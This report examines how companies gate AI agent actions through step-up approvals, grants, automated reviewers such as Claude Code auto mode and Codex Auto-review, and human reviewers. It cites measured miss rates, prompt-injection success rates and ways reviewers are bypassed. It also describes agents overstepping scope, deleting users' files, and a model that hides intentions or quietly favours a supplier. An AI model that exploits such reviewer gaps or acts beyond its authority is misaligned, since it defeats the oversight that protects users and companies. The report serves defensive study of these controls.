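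It may be easier to start from the reviewer's capacity. The finance manager might be able to read ten requests a day properly. The company would first reserve some of those ten places for actions that could cause very large losses, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, and then fill the rest with the requests that have the highest p × d × L. If checking the tenth request still saves €40 on average and costs €5, the company is skipping worthwhile checks and could justify paying for a second reviewer.

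A simple ranking like this ignores waiting time, which matters when several agents share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that the best order for answering agents' questions depends on everything in the queue, so ranking each question separately isn't optimal. In simulations, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The study looked at requests for missing information and assumed that the person always answers correctly. Its policy could therefore help a company order its queue, but the results don't show how many requests a reviewer can handle safely.

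## What happens after a trigger fires: pausing, checking and granting

When a trigger fires and the change warrants action under the decision rule, the system has to choose a response. It can ask a person, but for some transitions an option that takes less effort works just as well.

### Seven possible responses

The table lists the main responses, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

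| Response | What happens to the action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log and notify | It goes ahead, and someone gets a notice | Very little, but it prevents nothing |
| Slow down | It goes ahead at a limited rate | The agent's time |
| Preview or dry run | It waits while the system works out its effects | Seconds or minutes of computing |
| Automated reviewer | It waits for another model's verdict | A short delay and some wrong refusals |
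| Ask the user | It waits for the person who set the task | Minutes or hours, and attention |
| Ask a second person | It waits for someone else with authority | More delay, and two people's attention |
| Suspend access | The agent can no longer use its credential | All of the agent's work stops |

When the accounts-payable agent first opens the payroll folder, an automated reviewer is a reasonable first choice. It can look for an expense claim that explains the access, and ask the user if it finds none. But if the user is a junior clerk who isn't allowed to see salaries, the reviewer should ask the head of payroll instead.

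Before the agent exports the 4,000 supplier records, a dry run should show which columns the file will contain and where it will go. The export may need no further check if it is a list of company names for the firm's own archive, but the finance manager should review it if it would send bank account numbers to an outside server.

Logging the agent's actions or slowing it down does little good when it requests an administrator role, because with that role it could delete the log or remove the limit. It is better to refuse and offer the narrower permission needed to fix the payment draft. If the agent needs the full role, a second person should approve it, because the user wants the payments finished and so has a reason to say yes. Suspending access makes sense if the agent then starts searching for other people's access tokens.

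AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a simpler baseline in which agents can read without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and outside messages need stricter approval. It also recommends considering recent anomalies and how often the agent makes such requests, which could still catch an unusual read of the payroll folder. It advises against letting a language model make the final decision on the level of approval if the model sees the same untrusted content as the request, since a fraudster's hidden text could lead it to rate the risk as low. Fixed rules should set the level, with the model's rating as one input.

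The right response can also depend on the agent's record. In the draft proposal *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, Zagarella (2026) suggests moving an agent to a stricter level as soon as it fails one check, and relaxing only after a sustained run of good results. This is sensible for serious failures, but if 0.4% of checks failed by mistake, a harmless agent would move to a stricter level about once every 250 checks.

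### Following one request through the system

Suppose the agent tries to send the 4,000 records to the company's outside auditor. The system first has to hold the export where the agent can't release it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that this used to be easier, because the person who approved a change to shared code usually held the credential for making it. Now the agent may hold the credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can make the change without waiting for approval. The paper notes that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials.

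The proposed solution is an adapter, a separate program that holds the credential and checks the approval before performing the action. The accounts-payable agent could prepare the export, but only the adapter could send it. The company also has to block other ways of sending it, for example with network rules that stop the agent from reaching outside servers directly.

Next, the system saves a copy of the evidence before it notifies anyone. AWS recommends storing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences. If the reviewer saw a live file, the agent could change it between the notice and the decision, and an auditor could not later tell what the reviewer had seen.

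The system then sends the request to someone with authority over supplier data, here the finance manager. Company rules should determine the reviewer, because an agent that could choose its own might choose a careless one. In AWS's workflow service, the paused workflow issues a code that identifies the waiting step. The approval application returns the code with the manager's yes or no, so the manager never has to handle the code.

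The system records the manager's identity, the exact operation, the decision, and the times of the notice and the response. If the manager approves, the system issues a grant for this export, and the adapter sends the file. The grant expires once the adapter uses it, or at a set time if the export never runs.

### Tying an approval to the exact action

The manager might approve an export of names and addresses, and the agent might then add bank account numbers or change the destination. If the log records only that the manager approved an export at 10:14, the system can't detect either change.

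Bindschaedler and colleagues prevent this with a hash, a short code that a program computes from data. Any change to the data produces a different code. The approval record contains the hash of what the manager approved, and the adapter recomputes the hash just before acting. If the two hashes differ, the approval is void and the request goes back for review.

The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

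- The task passed through the approval step that the company's rules require for this action. An approval for a different branch of the workflow doesn't count.
- The reviewer decided under the same version of the rules, and the same state of the approval record, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
- The file or command matches the hash in the approval.
- If the system reused an earlier approval or applied an automatic rule, that approval or rule was valid for this case.

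The manager can also edit the request. If the manager deletes the address column, for example, the system stores hashes of the original file, the edit and the edited file, and the adapter accepts only the edited file.

For an export, the hash has to cover the file and its destination. A hash of the database query is not enough because the results can change after approval, as a command's list of targets can. The system should create the file before approval, keep it where the agent can't alter it, and send that copy once approved.

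If the connection fails and the adapter receives no reply after sending a payment, trying again could pay the supplier twice. The adapter therefore attaches an identifier derived from the approval record to every attempt, so the bank can recognise a repeat. This works only if the bank's system checks such identifiers.

The evidence for the design is still thin. The part that checks whether a workflow has the right approval steps made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflows, some with deliberate faults, but Bindschaedler and colleagues have not compared the whole design with a working approval system. The design handles only one reviewer per approval, so it would need an extension to require a second. It can prove that the manager approved this file, but not that the approval was right.

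### How far a grant should reach

A company could save time by letting one approval cover later actions of the same kind. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on records of past human decisions. For each new case, they looked for an earlier case that matched it on chosen features, reused the earlier decision, and compared it with what the person had decided in the new case.

| Type of work | Reviews that reuse would have replaced | Reused decisions that differed from the person's |
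|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Machine translations | 16.8% | about 32% |
| AI writing suggestions | 72.0% | about 38% |

Code changes matched only if the change and its test results were the same, which rarely happened. Writing suggestions matched if the preceding text and the prompt template were the same, even if the suggestion was different, so it isn't surprising that people often decided differently. A different decision doesn't prove that the reused one was wrong, because people can be inconsistent.

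A broader rule for translations did worse. It skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed automatic checks of terminology and structure, which didn't cover whether the text read well. About 63% of the extra decisions it made differed from the person's.

A grant should therefore specify everything that mattered to the decision. The grant for the auditor's file, for example, could cover the names and addresses of up to 4,100 suppliers, sent to one server before six o'clock. AWS similarly advises limiting a standing grant to a particular command, resource or pattern of arguments. The riskiest operations should get either no standing grant or one that someone must reconfirm at regular intervals.

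In the *Guarded Commits* design, every reuse of an approval creates a new record that points back to the original decision. The system also checks that the rules are unchanged and that the original reviewer still has the necessary authority. If the finance manager had moved to another department, their old approvals would no longer authorise new exports.

### When nobody answers

The finance manager may be on a flight when the request arrives. The system can then refuse the export, keep waiting, or let the agent do other work in the meantime.

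If no reviewer responds to a request for an irreversible action, the system should refuse it. AWS recommends first trying a second reviewer or a more senior manager, and then usually blocking the operation. OpenAI says Codex also doesn't run an action if its automated reviewer takes too long. Refusal can mean missing a deadline, so if a supplier payment is due at five o'clock, the request should reach a deputy well before then.

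Waiting indefinitely avoids a refusal, but the evidence gets older. By the next morning, the auditor may need a newer list, and the manager would be approving yesterday's. A long wait can also end the agent's session. On one AWS service, this happens after 15 minutes if the agent stops responding to status checks while it waits for a reviewer. The system should save the request outside the session so that it isn't lost.

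It is often best to let reversible work continue. The agent can process other invoices while the export waits, as long as that work doesn't depend on the manager approving the export. If it does, a refusal wastes that work too.

Treating silence as approval is reasonable only in narrow cases. Meta merges low-risk code changes after a waiting period unless someone objects, but an automated process has already approved them, and engineers can usually reverse a code change.

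The agent should also be able to tell a timeout from a refusal, and Codex displays the two separately. Timeouts shouldn't count as repeated refusals, but there should be a separate limit on how often an agent can resubmit an unanswered request.

### Standards for carrying the request

Four published standards can coordinate parts of this process across different companies' products. The OAuth challenge by Bertocci and Campbell requires a new login. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies a way to get a user's approval on their own device. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets a server request wider permissions. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages that can lead a service to end access mid-session.

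| Standard | What one system sends | Who answers | What the answer establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth step-up challenge | A refusal that states how strong or recent the login must be | The user, by logging in again | Identity |
| CIBA | A request for approval, with an optional short message | The user, usually on a phone | Identity and consent to the access |
| Model Context Protocol | A refusal that lists the missing permissions | The login server, after asking the user if necessary | Permission |
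| CAEP | A notice that a session, credential or risk level has changed | No person; the receiving service reacts | Nothing about identity or the action |

The OAuth challenge can set a maximum age for the login, which is five seconds in one of the standard's examples. Renewing a token doesn't reset the login time, so an agent can't satisfy the challenge that way. Under the standard, each service decides when to send a challenge. For the supplier export, a challenge would be most useful on the approval page, which could require the manager to have logged in during the past five minutes. The login would then identify who approved the export described on the page.

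With CIBA, the agent's software tells the login server which user it needs and what access it wants. The server replies with a request number and an expiry time, 120 seconds in the specification's example, and contacts the user's phone. The software then waits for a notification or checks for an answer, by default no more than once every five seconds. The request can still be pending, or it can have been refused or expired. If the user agrees, the software can use the request number once to get a token.

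This suits an agent that runs on a server, because the user doesn't have to be at the same machine. Fernandez and colleagues had call centres, bank counters and payment terminals in mind, where two minutes is probably long enough. A manager in a meeting needs longer, but the software can request a later expiry. A bigger limitation is that the optional message should be short, so the manager would have to read the details of the export somewhere else. The example message is "W4SCT", a code that helps the user match the prompt to the right transaction.

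The Model Context Protocol comes closer to checking the action itself, because the permissions a server requires can depend on the request's arguments. A server could let the agent export 20 records with its usual permission and require a bulk-export permission for 4,000. But when the user approves, the agent gets a token with broader permissions, which it may be able to use for other large exports until the token expires.

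Permissions can also accumulate. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software should request its earlier permissions together with the new ones so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. Bertocci and Campbell describe an alternative for step-up logins, in which the software keeps its ordinary token and uses a separate, short-lived one for the sensitive call. This approach would be safer for the export.

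Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and support for step-up requests has been uneven. In a February bug report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a Cursor user describes having to log out completely and consent again to add one permission.

None of these standards includes a check on whether the company wants this particular export. Some drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, are attempts to fill that gap, but they are proposals and may change or lapse. In one, a service challenges a single operation, the login server obtains any approval it needs, and the resulting token is evidence that someone authorised that operation. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) describes a server that represents the user and gives a human or AI decision-maker the agent's stated purpose, history and justification. For slow decisions,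 *Deferred Token Response* (Jacobsen, de Oliveira Niero and Gerber, 2026) would let a login server reply that the answer will come later.

### Detectors that report late

All of this assumes the trigger fires before the action. If a detector reports afterwards, as Microsoft Entra's offline detections do, the system can only restrict what the agent does next.

CAEP can carry that restriction to other services, and the standard covers "human or robotic users". If the company's monitoring system raises the agent's risk level from low to high, it can notify the accounting system and the file server, which can then reduce or end the agent's access. Without a notice, a service may keep accepting the agent's token until it expires. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for ended sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but not for risk levels,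 so a company should test whether its products exchange risk levels before relying on them to do so.

Most of the example messages from Cappalli and Tulshibagwale have a timestamp 168 seconds after the event they report. That delay is invented, but a real one of the same length would matter for an agent. At 50 operations a minute, a hundredth of the rate Okta gives, an agent would complete 140 operations before the message was sent.

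Slowing the agent down can make a late detector more useful. If the agent exports all 4,000 records in one call, a warning 168 seconds later comes too late to protect any of them. If the system limits exports to 100 records a minute, about 280 records have left by then, and revoking access protects the other 3,720. The limit would not affect the agent's usual exports of 20 records an hour.

A rate limit doesn't help when an agent requests the administrator role, because in 168 seconds the agent could create a second account with the same powers, which would keep working after the first account lost the role. The system has to check the request before it grants the role.

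## Automated reviewers as the first check

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code now send many risky actions to an automated reviewer before involving a person, mainly because of the volume of requests. A second model can decide on a request within seconds, at any hour, and leave only a few cases for a person to review.

The agent's own judgment is a poor substitute for a separate reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent's job is to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and developers can test and improve it independently of the agent.

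Agents also make simple mistakes. In a July statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted some users' files. The model would try to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder, then delete the home folder itself. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automated review.

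### Three tiers in Claude Code

The March 2026 design of Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, sorts actions into three tiers:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user has already allowed, but auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to run arbitrary programs. Otherwise, the reviewer would never receive the most dangerous commands.
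- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the reviewer, including web requests, changes outside the project folder and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

The third tier has two stages. In the first, the reviewer gives a one-word verdict and is told to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. The second stage is slower and runs only on flagged actions. The same model reviews the same material again, but reasons about it before deciding.

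Under this design, the accounts-payable agent could have read the payroll folder without review, because reading changes nothing. Claude Code has since added a first-access trigger for such cases. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code asks the user the first time Claude's file tools read something outside the working folders. The user can respond by allowing all such reads from then on, so the trigger may fire only once.

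### What the reviewers receive

Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the results of its tool calls. If the reviewer received the agent's messages, the agent could talk it into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Tool results are withheld because they could contain an attacker's instructions. If an invoice tells the accounts-payable agent to send the supplier list to a stranger, the reviewer receives the agent's attempt to send the list, which the user never requested, but not the invoice.

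In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where the agent got a value. If the agent cancels a payment, it may have looked up the payment number or made it up.

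Codex's reviewer receives more information, and OpenAI also lets it run read-only checks. This helps the reviewer trace a value to its source but exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

| | Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | Codex Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, at a low reasoning setting |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
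| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Results of tool calls | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

Anthropic uses a separate detector to scan tool results before the agent reads them and add a warning if they seem to contain an attack. Before an agent delegates work to a second agent, the reviewer checks the instructions, because they would later look as if they came from the user. It also checks the second agent's actions before the first agent receives the results.

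By November 2026, Anthropic had changed the default reviewer to Claude Sonnet 5 and was also giving it the project's standing instructions.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic's March tests measured false alarms on employees' real tool calls, and misses on a small set of real overeager actions and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stages used | False alarms (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 artificial leaks) |
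|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can't catch anything the first missed. It clears false alarms, but it also releases some harmful actions that the first stage had stopped.

Suppose again that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful. The second stage would prevent about 810 wrong refusals and let through about one more harmful action. If each wrong refusal costs €1 in lost work, the second stage is worthwhile only if the average harmful action causes less than about €800 in losses. That may be acceptable for routine programming. For exports of supplier data, a company might prefer to have a person review everything the first stage flags.

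The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. Random variation alone would allow a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the actions from cases that an employee had refused or that the company flagged afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook consent to something related for consent to the action itself. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude might then overwrite the code's shared history, which the user never mentioned. Similarly, a request to prepare the supplier file for the auditor is not permission to send the auditor every bank account number.

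As of March, Anthropic had not found instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. The current documentation requires a user who wants to clear a block to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

### Results for Codex

Codex's reviewer has a narrower job, because it considers only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, mostly requests to act outside the sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

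An approval rate of 99% shows that the reviewer causes little friction, but not that it is accurate. The separate acceptance test used requests that users had approved, and tired users approve some requests they shouldn't.

OpenAI measured recall, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses. Recall was 90.3% on artificial cases of overeager behaviour, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It was 99.3% on the three main categories of prompt injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. With other categories included, such as destructive deletion and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed.

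OpenAI's miss rate on overeager cases is 9.7% and Anthropic's is 17%, but these figures can't be used to rank the products because OpenAI's comes from artificial cases and Anthropic's from a few real ones.

### Auto mode compared with manual approval

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (at least 7 out of 10 on Anthropic's severity scale) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

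These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer seriously harmful sessions. If each mode had 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

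The grading may favour auto mode too. If the grading model also treats consent to something related as an explicit request, it will fail to count the kind of harm that auto mode tends to miss.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the comparison in a post announcing auto mode as the default. The direction of the result is still plausible, because auto mode also caught many more dangerous commands than people did in the company's experiment with 1,053 testers, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

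The same post reports two tests by outside firms that worked with Anthropic. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the reviewer to known examples.

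Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks bypassed, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is more informative about Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access, so Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison responded to Anthropic's figures by asking for more independent confirmation.

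### Independent tests with vague instructions

The first independent test of auto mode had much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files, that made the user's aim clear but left the exact targets or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority.

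Part of the problem was the second tier, where edits inside the project folder skipped the reviewer. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command for a job was missing, Claude often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others. Ji and colleagues note that their tasks were very different from Anthropic's ordinary traffic, so the results don't contradict the 17% figure.

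In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as a third coding agent, Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, 78 of 84 for Codex and 28 of 35 for Qwen Code.

Bad judgment does not explain all of these misses. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that the agent broke was in the benchmark's answer key but not in the user's request or any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. No reviewer could have known that rule, although a cautious one might have asked before letting the agent delete someone else's files.

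Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which targets the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

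Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter threshold can't do. It also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the added sentence. For the accounts-payable agent, such a sentence might be "cancel only drafts that you created this week for the Lyon office". However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which users' own instructions won't always be.

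Switching to a more powerful model did not reliably improve the reviewers. In this test, it reduced misses for neither Codex nor Qwen Code, although Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models made better reviewers. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and Claude Code blocks an action if it gets no answer. On 224 harmless actions from another benchmark, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

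Some of Codex's remaining misses came from how it combines two ratings, one for how well the user authorised an action and one for the action's risk. In one run with the scope stated, the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. In nearly all of those 16 approvals, its explanation included that the action was small, limited or reversible.

### Harm hidden inside a command

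A reviewer can also know exactly what the user wants without knowing what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one folder and the source code and its history in another.

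Anthropic's reviewer can examine a harmful script that the agent wrote during the session, because the script's text is in an earlier tool call, but it doesn't receive the contents of a script that was already in the project.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

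Of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 62.7% ended in harm with Claude Code's auto mode and 6.9% when Caper replaced it. On 682 more varied tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 10.0%. Caper also blocked fewer harmless versions of the hidden-harm tasks, 2.0% compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

The researchers designed both Caper and the hidden-harm benchmark. They also ran Claude Code with a different company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the figures don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. Previewing effects is also limited in accounts payable, because Caper can undo a database change inside its copy, but nobody can try out a real payment and then take it back.

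### Refusals with reasons

An automated reviewer would save people little time if every refusal stopped the work. Claude Code and Codex therefore return the refusal to the agent, with instructions to find a safer approach. If the accounts-payable agent learns that it can't send bank account numbers to the auditor, it can remove that column and try again. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, so a long task can continue after a few of them.

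Two cases from Wu and colleagues show how this works. In one, Caper refused a deployment command because the tool would also have overwritten a source file, and the agent copied the necessary files itself. In the other, a command to update a database would also have deleted three tables, so the agent made a backup and ran only the update script. With Caper, Claude Code safely completed 40.2% of the hidden-harm tasks, compared with 7.8% in auto mode. Some of that difference must come from Caper catching more of the harm.

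The reason for a refusal has to be specific to be useful. In most sessions, Claude Code now gives the agent only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". That wouldn't tell the accounts-payable agent whether the problem was the bank details or the destination. But an agent under an attacker's control could use a detailed reason to disguise its next attempt. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested attackers who adapt in this way. Both products limit repeated refusals, although Claude Code now lets an unattended run continue without the blocked action instead of shutting it down.

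Users can overrule some refusals. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Claude Code's reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of those actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### What a reviewer can't guarantee

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to ever provide certainty. Even without an attacker, the verdicts vary. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

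Fixed rules are better for actions that a company never wants. If a user tells Claude not to publish anything, the reviewer treats that as a reason to block publishing. But the reviewer finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, and Claude Code can remove it when shortening a long conversation. A deny rule in the settings stays in force even then.

Codex's reviewer also doesn't see actions inside the sandbox. If the accounts-payable agent's sandbox contains the list of draft payments, the agent could change the account number on fifty drafts without review. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison partly because most of the harm in their tests would have happened inside its default sandbox.

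Auto-review also doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. They recommend additional safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's reviewer ignores what the agent says about itself, so a false explanation won't help a plainly harmful action pass review. But a model that secretly favoured one supplier could prepare that supplier's payments first every week, and no single payment would give the reviewer a reason to refuse it.

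## How well people judge the requests they are shown

Even with an automated reviewer, some requests go to a person, either because the automated result is uncertain or because company rules require a human decision. The value of this human check depends on d, the chance that the person stops a harmful action. That chance was low in the largest recent experiment.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

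Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

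The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only the tester or only auto mode stopped a command, and the other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

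Having a person double-check the commands that the automated reviewer allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89% to 89.6%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused only six. They would have refused about 16 if they and the reviewer made mistakes independently, but they tended to miss the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains the decline, but it doesn't explain why testers approved five in six dangerous commands at the start. Showing people fewer prompts might keep their refusal rate near 17%, but raising it much further would require some other change.

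Some of the decline may also be due to differences between testers. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers may have been more likely to reach 50. Anthropic's post doesn't say whether the analysis allowed for this.

The experiment may underestimate how careful people are with their own work. The testers had none of their own code to lose, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do real harm. It is also unclear how many could recognise a dangerous command. The post's text calls them professional testers, while Anthropic's chart caption calls them developers.

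The planted command probably made the task easier for auto mode, because a command unrelated to the user's request stands out more than one that goes slightly too far. In Anthropic's March test, the reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions, compared with 11% of the planted commands. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this study, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

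Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. But 13.6% is a poor guide to how well a finance manager would judge a single request to export supplier data.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Figures from real use look more encouraging for step-up checks. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. If they do because plans are rarer and more meaningful, a step-up request might get similar attention.

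But people may reject plans more often than commands only because more plans need changes. Suppose people are equally attentive to both. They notice 60% of unwanted commands and 60% of plans that need changes, and they reject only those. If 5% of commands are unwanted, people will reject 3% of commands. If 65% of plans need changes, they will reject 39% of plans.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found some support for each explanation. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. A plan often reveals a misunderstanding or a poor approach before the work starts, so developers probably reject many plans just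 because they aren't good enough. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one.

However, the survey suggests that people who are careful with one kind of decision can be careless with another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference.

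Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

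Researchers could separate attention from quality by planting the same flaw in plans and in permission prompts and comparing how often people catch it. Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in prompts. Until someone runs that comparison, the 39% is weak evidence that people would judge step-up requests well.

### What browser warnings taught researchers

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown in the Firefox and Chrome web browsers. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For SSL warnings, which report a problem with a website's encrypted connection, they continued past a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

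WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers as saying that Chrome's high rate of ignored warnings could mean either that people were ignoring valid warnings or that Chrome was showing them too many invalid ones. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts could likewise mean that people approve requests they should question, or that too many of the prompts are unnecessary. The 2013 figures also suggest that Wang and colleagues are too pessimistic in saying that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings unread.

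Laboratory studies looked more directly at habituation, a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which the response to a security warning was weaker the second time and kept falling with each repetition. It also reports that people who learn to ignore warnings in one context may ignore them in similar contexts, and that attention recovers after a break.

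Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, found the same decline outside the laboratory. Over three weeks, people became much less likely to heed permission warnings, though the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. However, according to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026), a 2019 replication of a habituation study did not reproduce the original data, although it also changed the method by adding a payment.

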